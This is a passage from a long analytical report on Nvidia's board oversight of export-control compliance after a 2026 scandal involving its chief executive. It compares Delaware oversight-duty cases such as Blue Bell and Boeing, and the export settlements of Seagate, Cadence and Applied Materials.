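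Reporting to the whole board solves that problem but creates a worse one, because Huang, who is the compliance chief's boss, became a director again on 23 November. He is not on the nominating committee, which consists of independent directors. The other directors can still ask Huang to leave the room, as they do for executive sessions, but Nvidia has not promised that the compliance chief can attend those sessions.

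This could matter most in a case like the recent one. Reuters reported that Huang had relationships with two Nvidia employees, and Jones had cited the code of conduct in explaining the resignation. A compliance chief who received such a complaint would be investigating their own boss.

### The security chief and the intelligence team

Two other executives will report to Huang, including the Chief Security Officer. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, and Reuters both counted this as one of three new posts, but Nvidia had a security chief before the scandal, who regularly briefed the audit committee. Huang told the Senate that he was "elevating" the security chief to report directly to him, so the announcement contained two new posts and one promotion. Nvidia did not say whether the briefings to the audit committee would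 continue, though it would be strange to end them now.

The other is a Vice President of Global Intelligence/National Security, who will lead a new team of people with government experience. They will deal with the intelligence agencies and others who work on national security. A team like this might have helped in 2025, when US intelligence was tracking Alice Huang's contacts, because officials who want to warn a company need someone there they trust with the information. Huang testified that he never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her, a warning officials sometimes give to people a foreign service may be targeting.

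The difficulty is that the chief executive himself needed the warning. If an agency tells the vice president it is worried about Huang's contacts, the vice president should take this to independent directors without asking Huang first. The only reporting line Nvidia announced for this post is to Huang, so the oversight committee would have to arrange another route itself.

### Do the two teams still report to the committee?

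When Huang returned, Kress gave up the post of interim chief executive, so her daily supervision of the National Security Team and the Global Trade Compliance Team presumably passed to him. What happened to the oversight committee's direct line to both teams is harder to establish:

| Person or team | 17 November | 23 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trade Compliance Team | Oversight committee, with Kress for daily work | No change announced | Unclear, but the compliance chief will oversee trade compliance |
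| National Security Team | Oversight committee, with Kress for daily work | No change announced | Unclear, but a vice president will lead a new national security team |
| Chief Compliance Officer | No such post | Nominating committee | Huang and the board |
| Chief Security Officer | No change announced | No change announced | Huang |
| Vice President of Global Intelligence | No such post | No such post | Huang |

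When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it did not say whether the two teams would still report directly to the committee. On 30 November it described the new posts as "building on" the committee's creation, which suggests that the committee still had a role. Three days later Huang told the Senate that the compliance chief and the intelligence vice president would "help lead and work with" the export control team. He mentioned the oversight committee in the next sentence but did not say that the team reported to it.

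The direct line probably still exists formally, since the board set it up and has not publicly abolished it. In practice, the trade compliance team may soon have a new boss between it and the directors. This is normal in a large company, and a good compliance chief could make the team stronger. The change would weaken the committee only if the head of the team now needed permission to speak to Nora Johnson.

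The National Security Team's position is less certain. Nvidia called the vice president's team "new" but did not explain whether it would replace the existing team, absorb it or work beside it. If the new team takes over the old one's work, the committee could lose half of its direct reporting line without any announcement. Nvidia could clarify this by publishing an organisation chart.

### Fleet Intelligence

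On 30 November Nvidia also announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in 2025. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The software checks whether a chip is genuine and where it is, so that the customer can show this to BIS in an audit.

Suppose that Kallang Compute, the invented cloud company in Singapore, received all the servers it ordered for its data centre in Johor. They contain about 26,000 chips, but the site has enough electricity for only about 10,000. If Kallang installs the software on everything it switches on, about 10,000 chips will appear in Johor and the other 16,000 will not appear. Kallang may say, perhaps truthfully, that the missing chips are boxed in a warehouse, but Nvidia will know how many an inspector should find there. Nvidia did not publicly describe any such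 count when it visited Megaspeed's sites in October 2025.

As with a site visit, someone has to compare the result with everything Kallang received, including servers from other companies. A chip can also disappear from the system because it is broken or switched off, so staff will have to investigate many harmless cases to find a suspicious one.

The software covers a small share of Nvidia's chips so far. Nvidia said it covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, and at that price Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2026 would equal nearly six million chips. That estimate is too high because the revenue includes networking equipment, but even if the number were three million, the software would cover only around 3% of one year's sales.

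The requirement also leaves out many buyers. Nvidia's wording apparently exempts an American company with a data centre in Johor, as well as a foreign university or manufacturer that runs its own chips. A smuggler who knows this can pose as a manufacturer. Nvidia did not announce when the requirement would begin, whether it would apply to chips that customers already own, or what would happen to a customer who refused. Nvidia could stop selling chips to that customer, which would be a serious threat to a growing cloud company but less so to one that had already sent its chips to Shenzhen.

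A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If Kallang rents chips in Johor to a game developer in Shenzhen, the software will correctly show all of them in Johor, even if the arrangement breaks the November rule. Nvidia said it was applying the new remote access rules worldwide and supported a law to give them a firmer basis. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

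Huang acknowledged to the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is true, but saying so also serves Nvidia's interests as a chip seller. Nvidia can at least make sure that a warning from its own software reaches someone who can act on it. If the missing 16,000 chips belong to a large customer, an analyst will probably tell the head of trade compliance, who will tell the compliance chief, who reports to Huang.

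### Who can hire, dismiss and set pay?

Nvidia did not answer when Reuters asked why all three executives would report to Huang. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, predicted that the compliance post would be "more ceremonial than substantive". He suspected that it might even give Huang more freedom by creating a "facade of monitoring".

Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, thought it "perfectly normal" for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. A compliance chief who answers only to directors can become an outsider. Directors may meet once a quarter, while sales managers make decisions every day and are more likely to include someone who has the chief executive's attention. Adding Huang to the reporting line may therefore have improved on the plan of 23 November, though Nvidia could have added him without removing the nominating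 committee.

Balfour's approval was conditional. He said the critical question was which reporting line carried the authority "to hire, fire and determine compensation". He added that a company seen as politically protected has to show that its safeguards would work without that protection.

Kallang might order servers for a data centre in Japan, a sale that needs no licence if no large Chinese customer will use them. If the compliance chief doubted Kallang's account of its customers and wanted to refuse the order, but Huang wanted to ship it, either could take the dispute to the board, though they would not face the same risk. If Huang alone could dismiss the compliance chief, the chief might win the argument and still be dismissed a few months later. If dismissal needed the consent of independent directors, Huang would have to explain to them why he wanted to remove the person who objected.

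Nvidia has not said which of these would apply. At most companies the chief executive can dismiss the people who report to him unless the board has reserved that decision. Publicity might protect the compliance chief for a while, because Huang could hardly dismiss the first person in the job while Congress, California and the FBI were all asking questions. That protection will fade as the public loses interest, and a compliance chief will probably need it most in a few years, when the company is again in a hurry to sell.

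It is also unclear who will make the appointment. An external candidate would have no past decisions at Nvidia to defend and no existing loyalty to Huang. But if Huang chooses among the candidates, he can pick the one who seems least likely to cause trouble. The directors may not notice, because a cautious lawyer and a deferential one can seem alike in an interview. The oversight committee could reduce this risk by interviewing the finalists without him.

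Nvidia's existing rules are a little more reassuring about pay. The compensation committee, on which Dabiri sits, approves executives' pay. If the compliance chief counts as an executive, independent directors will have the final word, although such committees commonly start from the chief executive's proposal. In fiscal 2026 the top executives' cash bonus depended on revenue. Refusing one order would barely change that bonus, but a strict policy towards young cloud companies might noticeably reduce it, so a compliance chief in the same plan could lose money by adopting such a policy.

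When Busenbark judged the post, nobody held it yet and Nvidia had not published its terms, though he may still turn out to be right. Before accepting, a strong candidate can still ask for a contract that lets only independent directors dismiss them, a bonus that does not depend on sales, and regular meetings with the oversight committee without Huang. Nvidia would find it awkward to refuse, because a well-known compliance lawyer who turned down the job over those terms might tell people why.

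## Blue Bell and Boeing: two boards that had no committee for their main risk

Directors who leave compliance to a chief executive may later have to defend that choice in court. Nvidia is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), so Delaware law sets its directors' duties wherever shareholders sue. The cases that did most to strengthen directors' duty to monitor central risks, known as the oversight duty, involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell and the aircraft maker Boeing.

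### The Caremark test

The duty dates to a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about how directors run Delaware companies, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of lawbreaking reaches them.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court settled the test judges still use. Directors are liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. The shareholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, but the directors had a compliance department and received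 its reports. The court held that a reporting system can fail even when directors act in good faith.

Most of these "Caremark claims" fail. The Court of Chancery called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The bar remained very high, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (2025).

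The main obstacle is proving bad faith. A board that hears about export controls once a year from a poorly prepared manager has probably been careless, but it has a reporting system and has not obviously ignored anything.

Procedure makes the claim even harder. The claim belongs to the company because the company suffered the loss, so the board normally decides whether to sue. To bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, a shareholder must first ask the directors to act or show that asking would be pointless because too many of them are compromised. The shareholder must show this with specific facts, and must do so before questioning witnesses.

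### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, based in Texas, made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food, killed three people who had eaten its products. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It survived on rescue financing that, according to Mondaq, heavily diluted existing shareholders' stakes.

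Jack Marchand, one of those shareholders, inspected the company's records before he sued. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but none appeared in the minutes of that year's board meetings, according to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2018. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019, concluding that, on the facts Marchand alleged, the board had made no "good faith" effort to oversee food safety. Willkie (2019) put the lack of a board committee on food safety first among the allegations that persuaded the court. The directors also had no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to them.

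The directors answered that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court was not persuaded, because rules about how to clean a factory do not show that the directors were checking whether anyone cleaned it. For the same reason, Nvidia's directors could not defend themselves just by pointing out that the company employs a Global Trade Compliance Team, and would have to show what the team told them.

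The Supreme Court decided only that the case could go ahead, and the parties later settled for $60 million, so no court ruled on whether the directors were liable.

### Boeing's two crashes

In October 2018, flight control software repeatedly forced down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX, which then crashed near Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board (LexPlug, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. By 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

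Boeing's board had committees for audit, pay and other subjects, but none directly responsible for aircraft safety. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee only after the second crash. Shareholders sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*), and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of their claims against the directors to proceed.

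The D&O Diary (2021) explained that Zurn accepted both kinds of Caremark claim. The shareholders alleged that before the Indonesian crash, the board had no means of overseeing safety. They said it did not discuss safety regularly and that employees' complaints had no way to reach the directors. Managers occasionally mentioned safety to the board, but only when they chose to, and Zurn did not consider that a system.

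The Indonesian crash was an obvious warning to Boeing's directors, but they held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. Management assured them that the plane was safe. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs, and the Ethiopian crash followed within weeks.

According to Weil (2021), Boeing had given the shareholders its board records, and Zurn reasoned that if those records contained nothing to support the directors' defence, she could infer that no such evidence existed. She concluded that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* noted, even though the officers knew far more about the plane.

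Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) report in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that the Boeing case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by 2020. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety or engineering expertise and to create an ombudsperson role for employee concerns.

### What Boeing's safety committee achieved

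Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years when a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not put the bolts back.

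The failure does not prove that the committee was useless, because directors can't inspect bolts and the committee might have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about. It would be fairer to judge the committee by whether it had learned that workers sometimes opened up aircraft without recording it and, if so, what it did, but its minutes are not public.

There is better evidence about Boeing below board level. After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel, which in February 2024 reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees. The panel had worked for about a year, and much of that work came before the door plug failed. A board committee is partly meant to notice such gaps, but it can easily miss them if it hears mainly from senior managers.

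Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, heard another Caremark case about Boeing and dismissed it in full on 13 August 2026. The shareholders cannot file the same claims again. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, reported that she stressed the deference courts owe to directors. Zurn had once ruled against Boeing's board, so she was not hostile to such claims in general. Her dismissal doesn't establish that the board oversaw safety well, because directors can oversee it badly in good faith.

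This history should give Nvidia's directors some comfort, but it should reassure its customers and regulators less. A committee seems much better at protecting directors from lawsuits than at preventing errors like Boeing's failure to reinstall bolts.

### How Nvidia's board compares

Export compliance is arguably a central risk for Nvidia, because the US government decides where the company may sell the most advanced versions of its main product. LaCroix (2026), in *Nvidia, Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk*, quotes a shareholder complaint alleging that the government treats Nvidia's best chips "as national-security assets". LaCroix thinks that attention to Huang's private life has obscured the export controls behind the affair.

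Chip diversion is harder for a board to notice than contaminated food. Contaminated ice cream kills customers and closes the factory, whereas a chip diverted from Johor to Shanghai works just as well, and Nvidia has already received the money. The company suffers only if officials or investors find out, so directors who watch its sales and profits will see no sign of trouble until then. Nvidia's directors therefore need a system for finding diversion even more than Blue Bell's directors needed one for finding listeria, because customers falling ill would eventually have alerted Blue Bell's board anyway.

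The shareholders' weakest argument is that Nvidia's board had no system for overseeing trade compliance. Its nominating committee was already responsible for this, while Blue Bell's board had no comparable committee for food safety.

SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached in 2020, is a closer match to Nvidia. Its board had assigned cybersecurity to its audit committee and its nominating and governance committee, but neither reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery called this reporting "subpar" but dismissed the Caremark claim because the board did have a reporting system, even if a poor one. If that system was enough, three meetings a year of Nvidia's nominating committee probably were too.

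Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors responsible when their own company breaks a law. SolarWinds' directors had an advantage because the hackers, rather than the company, had broken the law. Nvidia's directors would not have that advantage if the company sold chips knowing that they would go on to China without a licence. Nobody has proved that it did, and Huang testified that Nvidia had complied with the export laws.

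A claim that the directors ignored warnings is more dangerous for them. Officials, reporters and a short seller had raised suspicions about Megaspeed well before November 2026. But a shareholder has to show that the directors knew of the warnings and chose to do nothing, and most of the warnings went to managers or to the public. Warren's June letter is useful evidence for a shareholder because it gave at least one independent director, the audit committee's chair, a written warning about diversion.

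Nvidia responded to some of the warnings by putting Megaspeed on its no-sell list and holding its own inquiry. Sonnenfeld and Tian ask who conducted that inquiry, whether it reported to independent directors, and whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed. If the directors read the findings and asked how the staff had counted the chips, they probably did enough. If they only heard that Huang considered the matter closed, they behaved somewhat like Boeing's directors between the crashes, though the warning to Nvidia's board was much less obvious.

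Huang told House members that by early 2026 he was personally aware of evidence of chip diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He was a director at the time, but judges assess each director separately, so his knowledge does not count against directors he never told.

### The lawsuits since November

An investor filed the first suit on 9 November, the day after Huang's email to employees, as Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy* reported. Others followed quickly:

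| Filed in 2026 | Court | Who would receive any money | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Federal court, Northern California | Investors | Nvidia and Huang misled investors |
| 11 November | Federal court, Northern California | Nvidia | Huang and the directors harmed the company, with an emphasis on export controls |
| 18 November | Federal court, Northern California | Nvidia | Huang, Kress and the directors issued misleading filings connected with Megaspeed |
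| 4 December | Delaware Court of Chancery | Nvidia | The directors should not have rehired Huang |

The list is incomplete, since at least four investor suits were pending in San Francisco by early December and lawyers expected many more. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a California suit, possibly the one filed on 11 November, in which a shareholder accuses directors and executives of ignoring red flags while insiders traded $2 billion of shares.

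The investors' class action is the larger financial threat, but it mainly concerns what Nvidia told the market, while the derivative suits test the directors' oversight. The class action covers people who bought shares between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026, and investors have until 8 January 2027 to apply to lead it (Levine (2026), in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*).

Steve Schnipper, who filed the derivative suit on 18 November, accuses the defendants of breach of duty, gross mismanagement and false proxy statements. He wants changes to Nvidia's governance as well as damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Nvidia announced the oversight committee the day before he filed, and its lawyers may argue that the company has already made much of the change he wants. A settlement could still add what the announcement left out,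 such as a public charter or a rule that only independent directors may dismiss the compliance chief. Boeing's settlement included similar terms.

The Delaware suit comes from Rob Jennis, trustee of a family trust that owns Nvidia shares. He argues that the directors knew Trump's endorsement was "no substitute for their own investigation" and rehired Huang before that investigation was complete. The suit differs from an ordinary oversight claim because it challenges a deliberate decision, and judges rarely second-guess a decision by independent directors who took advice. Jennis therefore alleges that at least half of the eleven directors cannot act independently of Huang. His main evidence is that they all voted to take Huang back, but independent directors would have done the same if they thought he was the best person for the job.

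Jennis also alleges that the board found Huang had "lied to it for a year". If that is true, the reinstatement is harder to defend, but it helps the directors against the other derivative suits, because they couldn't have consciously ignored a warning that the chief executive hid from them.

He suggests that Nvidia's losses might include a $290 billion share buyback plan, on the theory that Huang's concealment had inflated the share price, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*. The loss on that theory would be far smaller, because Nvidia received shares for its money and would have lost only the amount it overpaid for those it actually bought.

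Reed Kathrein, a lawyer at Hagens Berman, called the derivative cases particularly strong, but his firm is looking for clients to sue Nvidia. The cases look less strong given how many Caremark claims fail. Nvidia weakened its position on 4 December, when it said that it could not file its quarterly report on time because of material weaknesses in its internal controls. It also said that the board was independently investigating whether Huang's conduct had led to violations of US law. Directors should respond to a warning with an investigation like that, and shareholders will ask why this one did not begin a year earlier.

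In October 2026 a shareholder filed a similar suit in Delaware against the directors of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, over their oversight of export controls, LaCroix reported. That case is a month or two ahead of Nvidia's and could produce an earlier ruling on whether export compliance counts as a central risk. Investors in the server maker Super Micro brought a class action over export controls in the spring, according to The D&O Diary (2026).

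### Which records shareholders can see

Marchand and the Boeing shareholders both built their cases on company records. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect such records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Before 2025, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over more than formal board papers. In one 2022 case, a judge did so because the company's public account did not "match up" with the minutes (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Section 220 Decisions Amplify Stockholders’ Rights to Inspect Books and Records* (2022)).

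Nvidia shareholders have sued for company records before. Some suspected that executives had made misleading statements on earnings calls and then sold shares at inflated prices. According to Justia's *NVIDIA Corporation v. City of Westland Police & Fire Retirement System*, the Court of Chancery ordered Nvidia to give them records. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2022.

Delaware narrowed this right on 25 March 2025 by passing SB 21. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* attributes the law to fears that companies would leave for other states. Shareholders can now normally get the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for them, and the questionnaires on which directors declare their ties to the company. To get emails or text messages, shareholders generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific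 records are essential.

The change matters a good deal for the suits against Nvidia's directors. The nominating committee's minutes should show whether managers ever mentioned Megaspeed, but any messages in which Huang told a director not to worry about it would be much harder to get. Shareholders can demand such messages through ordinary litigation once their case survives a motion to dismiss, but they may need them to defeat that motion.

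SB 21 also strengthened the presumption that a listed company's directors are independent once its board has found them so, as Nvidia's board did for everyone except Huang. According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, the Court of Chancery rejected a shareholder's attempt to bypass the board when it first interpreted the new presumption. This is especially unfavorable for Jennis. The presumption should matter less where directors face a serious risk of personal liability, as Boeing's did, because that risk compromises them even if they are independent of the chief executive.

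The shareholders who sued in the first few days are unlikely to have had time to obtain records. Another shareholder could inspect the minutes first and file a stronger complaint next year, but would risk missing the deadline. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that asking for records does not automatically pause the three-year limit on such claims, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Derivative Suit* (2026). Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner in November 2023, so a claim about that decision may already be too late, unless a judge accepts that Huang's concealment delayed the deadline.

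### What the new committee does for the directors

From 17 November 2026, it will be very hard to argue that Nvidia's board has no system for overseeing export controls. Nvidia has promised regular committee meetings, the kind of arrangement the courts found missing at Blue Bell and Boeing.

A judge will ask what the directors did while Megaspeed was buying chips, and they cannot cite the committee because it did not exist then. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later improvement, such as the committee's creation, to prove earlier fault, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. Claims about the Megaspeed sales pose little risk to Nora Johnson, who joined the board later, but more to Neal and Dabiri, who were already directors.

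The committee also makes it easier to prove what the directors knew. Suppose the head of trade compliance tells it in January that the invented Kallang Compute has ordered servers for a hall that does not exist, and the minutes record the warning. If the minutes also show that the directors sent an expert to Johor and asked Huang to hold the order, they are the directors' best defence. If the committee never discusses the subject again and the servers disappear, a shareholder can obtain the minutes, even under the 2025 law, as written proof that three directors knew about the warning.

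Keeping the committee's minutes vague, as a cautious lawyer might therefore advise, would be risky because the judge in the Boeing case held gaps in the record against the directors. Without detailed minutes, members might also forget to ask at the April meeting whether Kallang had built the hall.

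## Seagate and Cadence: what export settlements have required of companies

Shareholders can sue Nvidia's directors, but BIS can fine the company or stop it from exporting, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. In recent settlements with three American technology companies, the two agencies set out what they want from a company that has admitted breaking the export rules. No agency has established that Nvidia broke them, and Nvidia's board created the oversight committee voluntarily.

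### Seagate and Huawei

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List in May 2019. Foreign factories could still supply it with many of their own goods, so in August 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to some foreign-made products. Under this "foreign direct product rule", a seller needed a licence if it knew that a listed Huawei company was involved in the deal and if major equipment in the factory was the product of certain US technology.

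Seagate, a Californian company, made hard drives in several Asian countries, Northern Ireland and the United States. Its factories used a laser system to find defects on disks, and other machines to etch and coat components. All of this equipment met the rule's definition. BIS counted such equipment at any stage of production, but Seagate considered only the last stage and concluded that it could sell to Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*.

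The only two hard drive makers besides Seagate publicly stopped selling to Huawei. In September 2020 Seagate's finance chief said he saw no "particular restriction", though the company was still finishing its assessment. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives and signed a three-year agreement with it in December. In January 2021 a company that made some of Seagate's factory machines warned Seagate in writing that the machines fell under the rule, but Seagate kept shipping. Between January and September 2021 Seagate also approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei, including $350 million that it approved within minutes of a request.

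Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, before stopping in September 2021. In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, which it said was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales (*BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC*, 2023). Seagate is paying it in quarterly instalments until July 2028.

BIS also required three audits of Seagate's export compliance, one by an outside consultant and two by the company itself. BIS receives the results of all three. It also imposed a suspended five-year denial of export privileges, which it can activate if Seagate misses a payment or an audit. The denial would bar the company from dealing in anything covered by US export rules. BIS did not assign Seagate's board any task or require the company to put a particular executive in charge.

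### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its customers included China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's top military body. BIS put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. The same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need licences.

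Cadence kept supplying the university until September 2020 through an account called Central South CAD Center. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) lists 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million. Salespeople at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew the center was another name for the university. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters and to use the center's name in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on the campus, and some contracts named the university as the customer. In 2019 a sales director had a weekly email recalled and resent without its reference to the Chinese army.

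Although the salespeople hid the connection from compliance staff, much of the evidence was in Cadence's ordinary business records. Its customer database listed professors with university email addresses and gave the center's address as 54 Beiya Road, while the university was at 54 Deya Road in the same city. Through 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer. That officer had trained some of the salespeople involved to report warning signs such as a customer at a prohibited address.

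Commissions explain only part of the behaviour. Commissions that may have come from this account made up almost half of the account manager's 2020 pay, but less than 1.5% for each of three higher-ranking colleagues.

In mid-2020 a new BIS rule on military customers prompted Cadence's compliance staff to review its Chinese accounts. They found the university email addresses and the equipment on campus, and Cadence closed the account in September. The head of the center then complained to a Cadence executive and mentioned that the center was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Senior executives circulated the message, but Cadence still agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium. It did check that Phytium was a separate legal company and got a written promise that no listed organisation would use the tools. Cadence supplied Phytium for about four months and stopped at the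 end of March 2021, a week before BIS listed that company too.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. The Justice Department set a fine of $72.5 million and a forfeiture of $45.3 million, and BIS (2025) imposed a penalty of $95 million. Credits for overlapping payments reduced the total to $140.6 million, according to *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner et al.).

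Cadence's compliance terms are much more detailed than Seagate's. Cadence is on probation for three years, during which it must report to prosecutors annually and tell them promptly about any evidence of new export crimes. It must also vet new customers, review existing ones periodically, protect whistleblowers and commission independent internal audits. One or more senior executives must run the compliance programme, with enough resources, an "adequate level of autonomy from management" and the authority to go directly to the board or one of its committees. At the end of the three years, the chief executive or another authorised officer must certify that the programme meets the terms, and a deliberately false certificate could be a crime.

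Cadence's directors have to visibly support the programme and take training. They also had to approve the guilty plea, which they did by formal resolution. But the Justice Department did not require them to set up a committee or review particular sales.

### Applied Materials and SMIC

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that change the electrical properties of silicon by firing charged particles into it. One of its largest customers was SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it now needed a licence to send many of its products to SMIC, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

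Applied had already planned to keep selling by starting to build the machines in Massachusetts, sending them to South Korea for further assembly and testing, and shipping them from there to China. The day after BIS's letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Applied estimated that losing SMIC entirely would cost it more than $1 billion a year. Between March 2021 and June 2022, it sent equipment for 54 machines to SMIC by this route. Including two attempted shipments, the equipment was worth about $126 million, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

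Applied's trade compliance staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign products. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules. Nearly all the parts came from Massachusetts, and Applied used the new process only for SMIC. While shipping through Korea, it was applying for licences to send the same kind of equipment directly.

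Applied's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but compliance staff overrode the block whenever a shipment met their own checklist. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia's team can block a shipment. Applied's experience suggests that directors should also ask who can override a block, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the legal reasoning.

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. It also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges, which it suspended. The company had to conduct two internal audits of its shipments to China, certify its compliance annually, and continue its training and anonymous hotline. The compliance employees and the senior trade and production executives responsible had left the company, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).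 As in Seagate's case, BIS did not assign the board any task.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq noted that BIS usually settles for less than the maximum because of mitigating factors. Applied had a compliance programme and had sought more than 1,100 export licences over the years, and BIS accepted that the company's staff had misunderstood the law. None of this reduced the penalty, but it may have mattered to prosecutors. Applied said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related investigations without action, Azernews reported. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove that a company broke the export rules knowingly and willfully, which BIS does not have to prove to impose a civil penalty.

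### Nvidia's committee compared with the settlements

| | Seagate, 2023 | Cadence, 2025 | Applied Materials, 2026 | Nvidia, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Admitted | Admitted, as a crime | Admitted | None established |
| Payment | $300 million, about 27% of the value sold | $140.6 million, about three times the value sold | $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods | None |
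| Who answers for compliance | The company, with no executive specified | A senior executive with access to the board | The company, with yearly certifications | A compliance chief under Huang and the board, not yet hired |
| The board's task | None | Visible support and training | None | Three directors oversee compliance |
| What the government receives | Three audits, one of them external | Yearly reports | Two internal audits | Nothing announced |
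| If the company fails | BIS can stop its exports | New criminal charges | BIS can stop its exports | No set consequence |

Nvidia has given its directors a larger part in export compliance than either agency required of these three companies. This is probably because BIS and prosecutors mostly care whether a company obeys the rules, and let the company decide how its board divides the work.

The settlements are stricter about evidence and deadlines. All three companies formally agreed to the terms, but they did so to avoid something worse. Nvidia's board could dissolve the oversight committee at its next meeting without breaking any promise to the government. The board could make the committee more credible by commissioning an external audit like Seagate's and sending BIS the results. Nvidia's lawyers might well object, because an audit that found violations would give BIS a case against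 the company.

Cadence's terms are also a useful standard for Nvidia's future compliance chief. They allow the executive in charge of compliance to report to the chief executive, provided they also have direct access to the directors. Nvidia's plan of 30 November may meet that requirement, but the compliance chief's independence will depend largely on who can dismiss them, which Nvidia has not disclosed.

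### Could a board committee have prevented these sales?

A committee would have had the best chance of preventing the violation at Seagate, where nobody had hidden anything important. The rule was public, both competitors had stopped selling, and a supplier had sent a warning. A director who read the news could have asked why Seagate's lawyers disagreed with everyone else's, and a second opinion from an export lawyer would have cost almost nothing compared with the $300 million penalty. At Applied, an outside specialist would probably have noticed that the compliance staff were using a test from customs law. Nvidia's oversight committee therefore needs advisers who know export law in detail, as well as the national security experience the company mentioned on 23 November.

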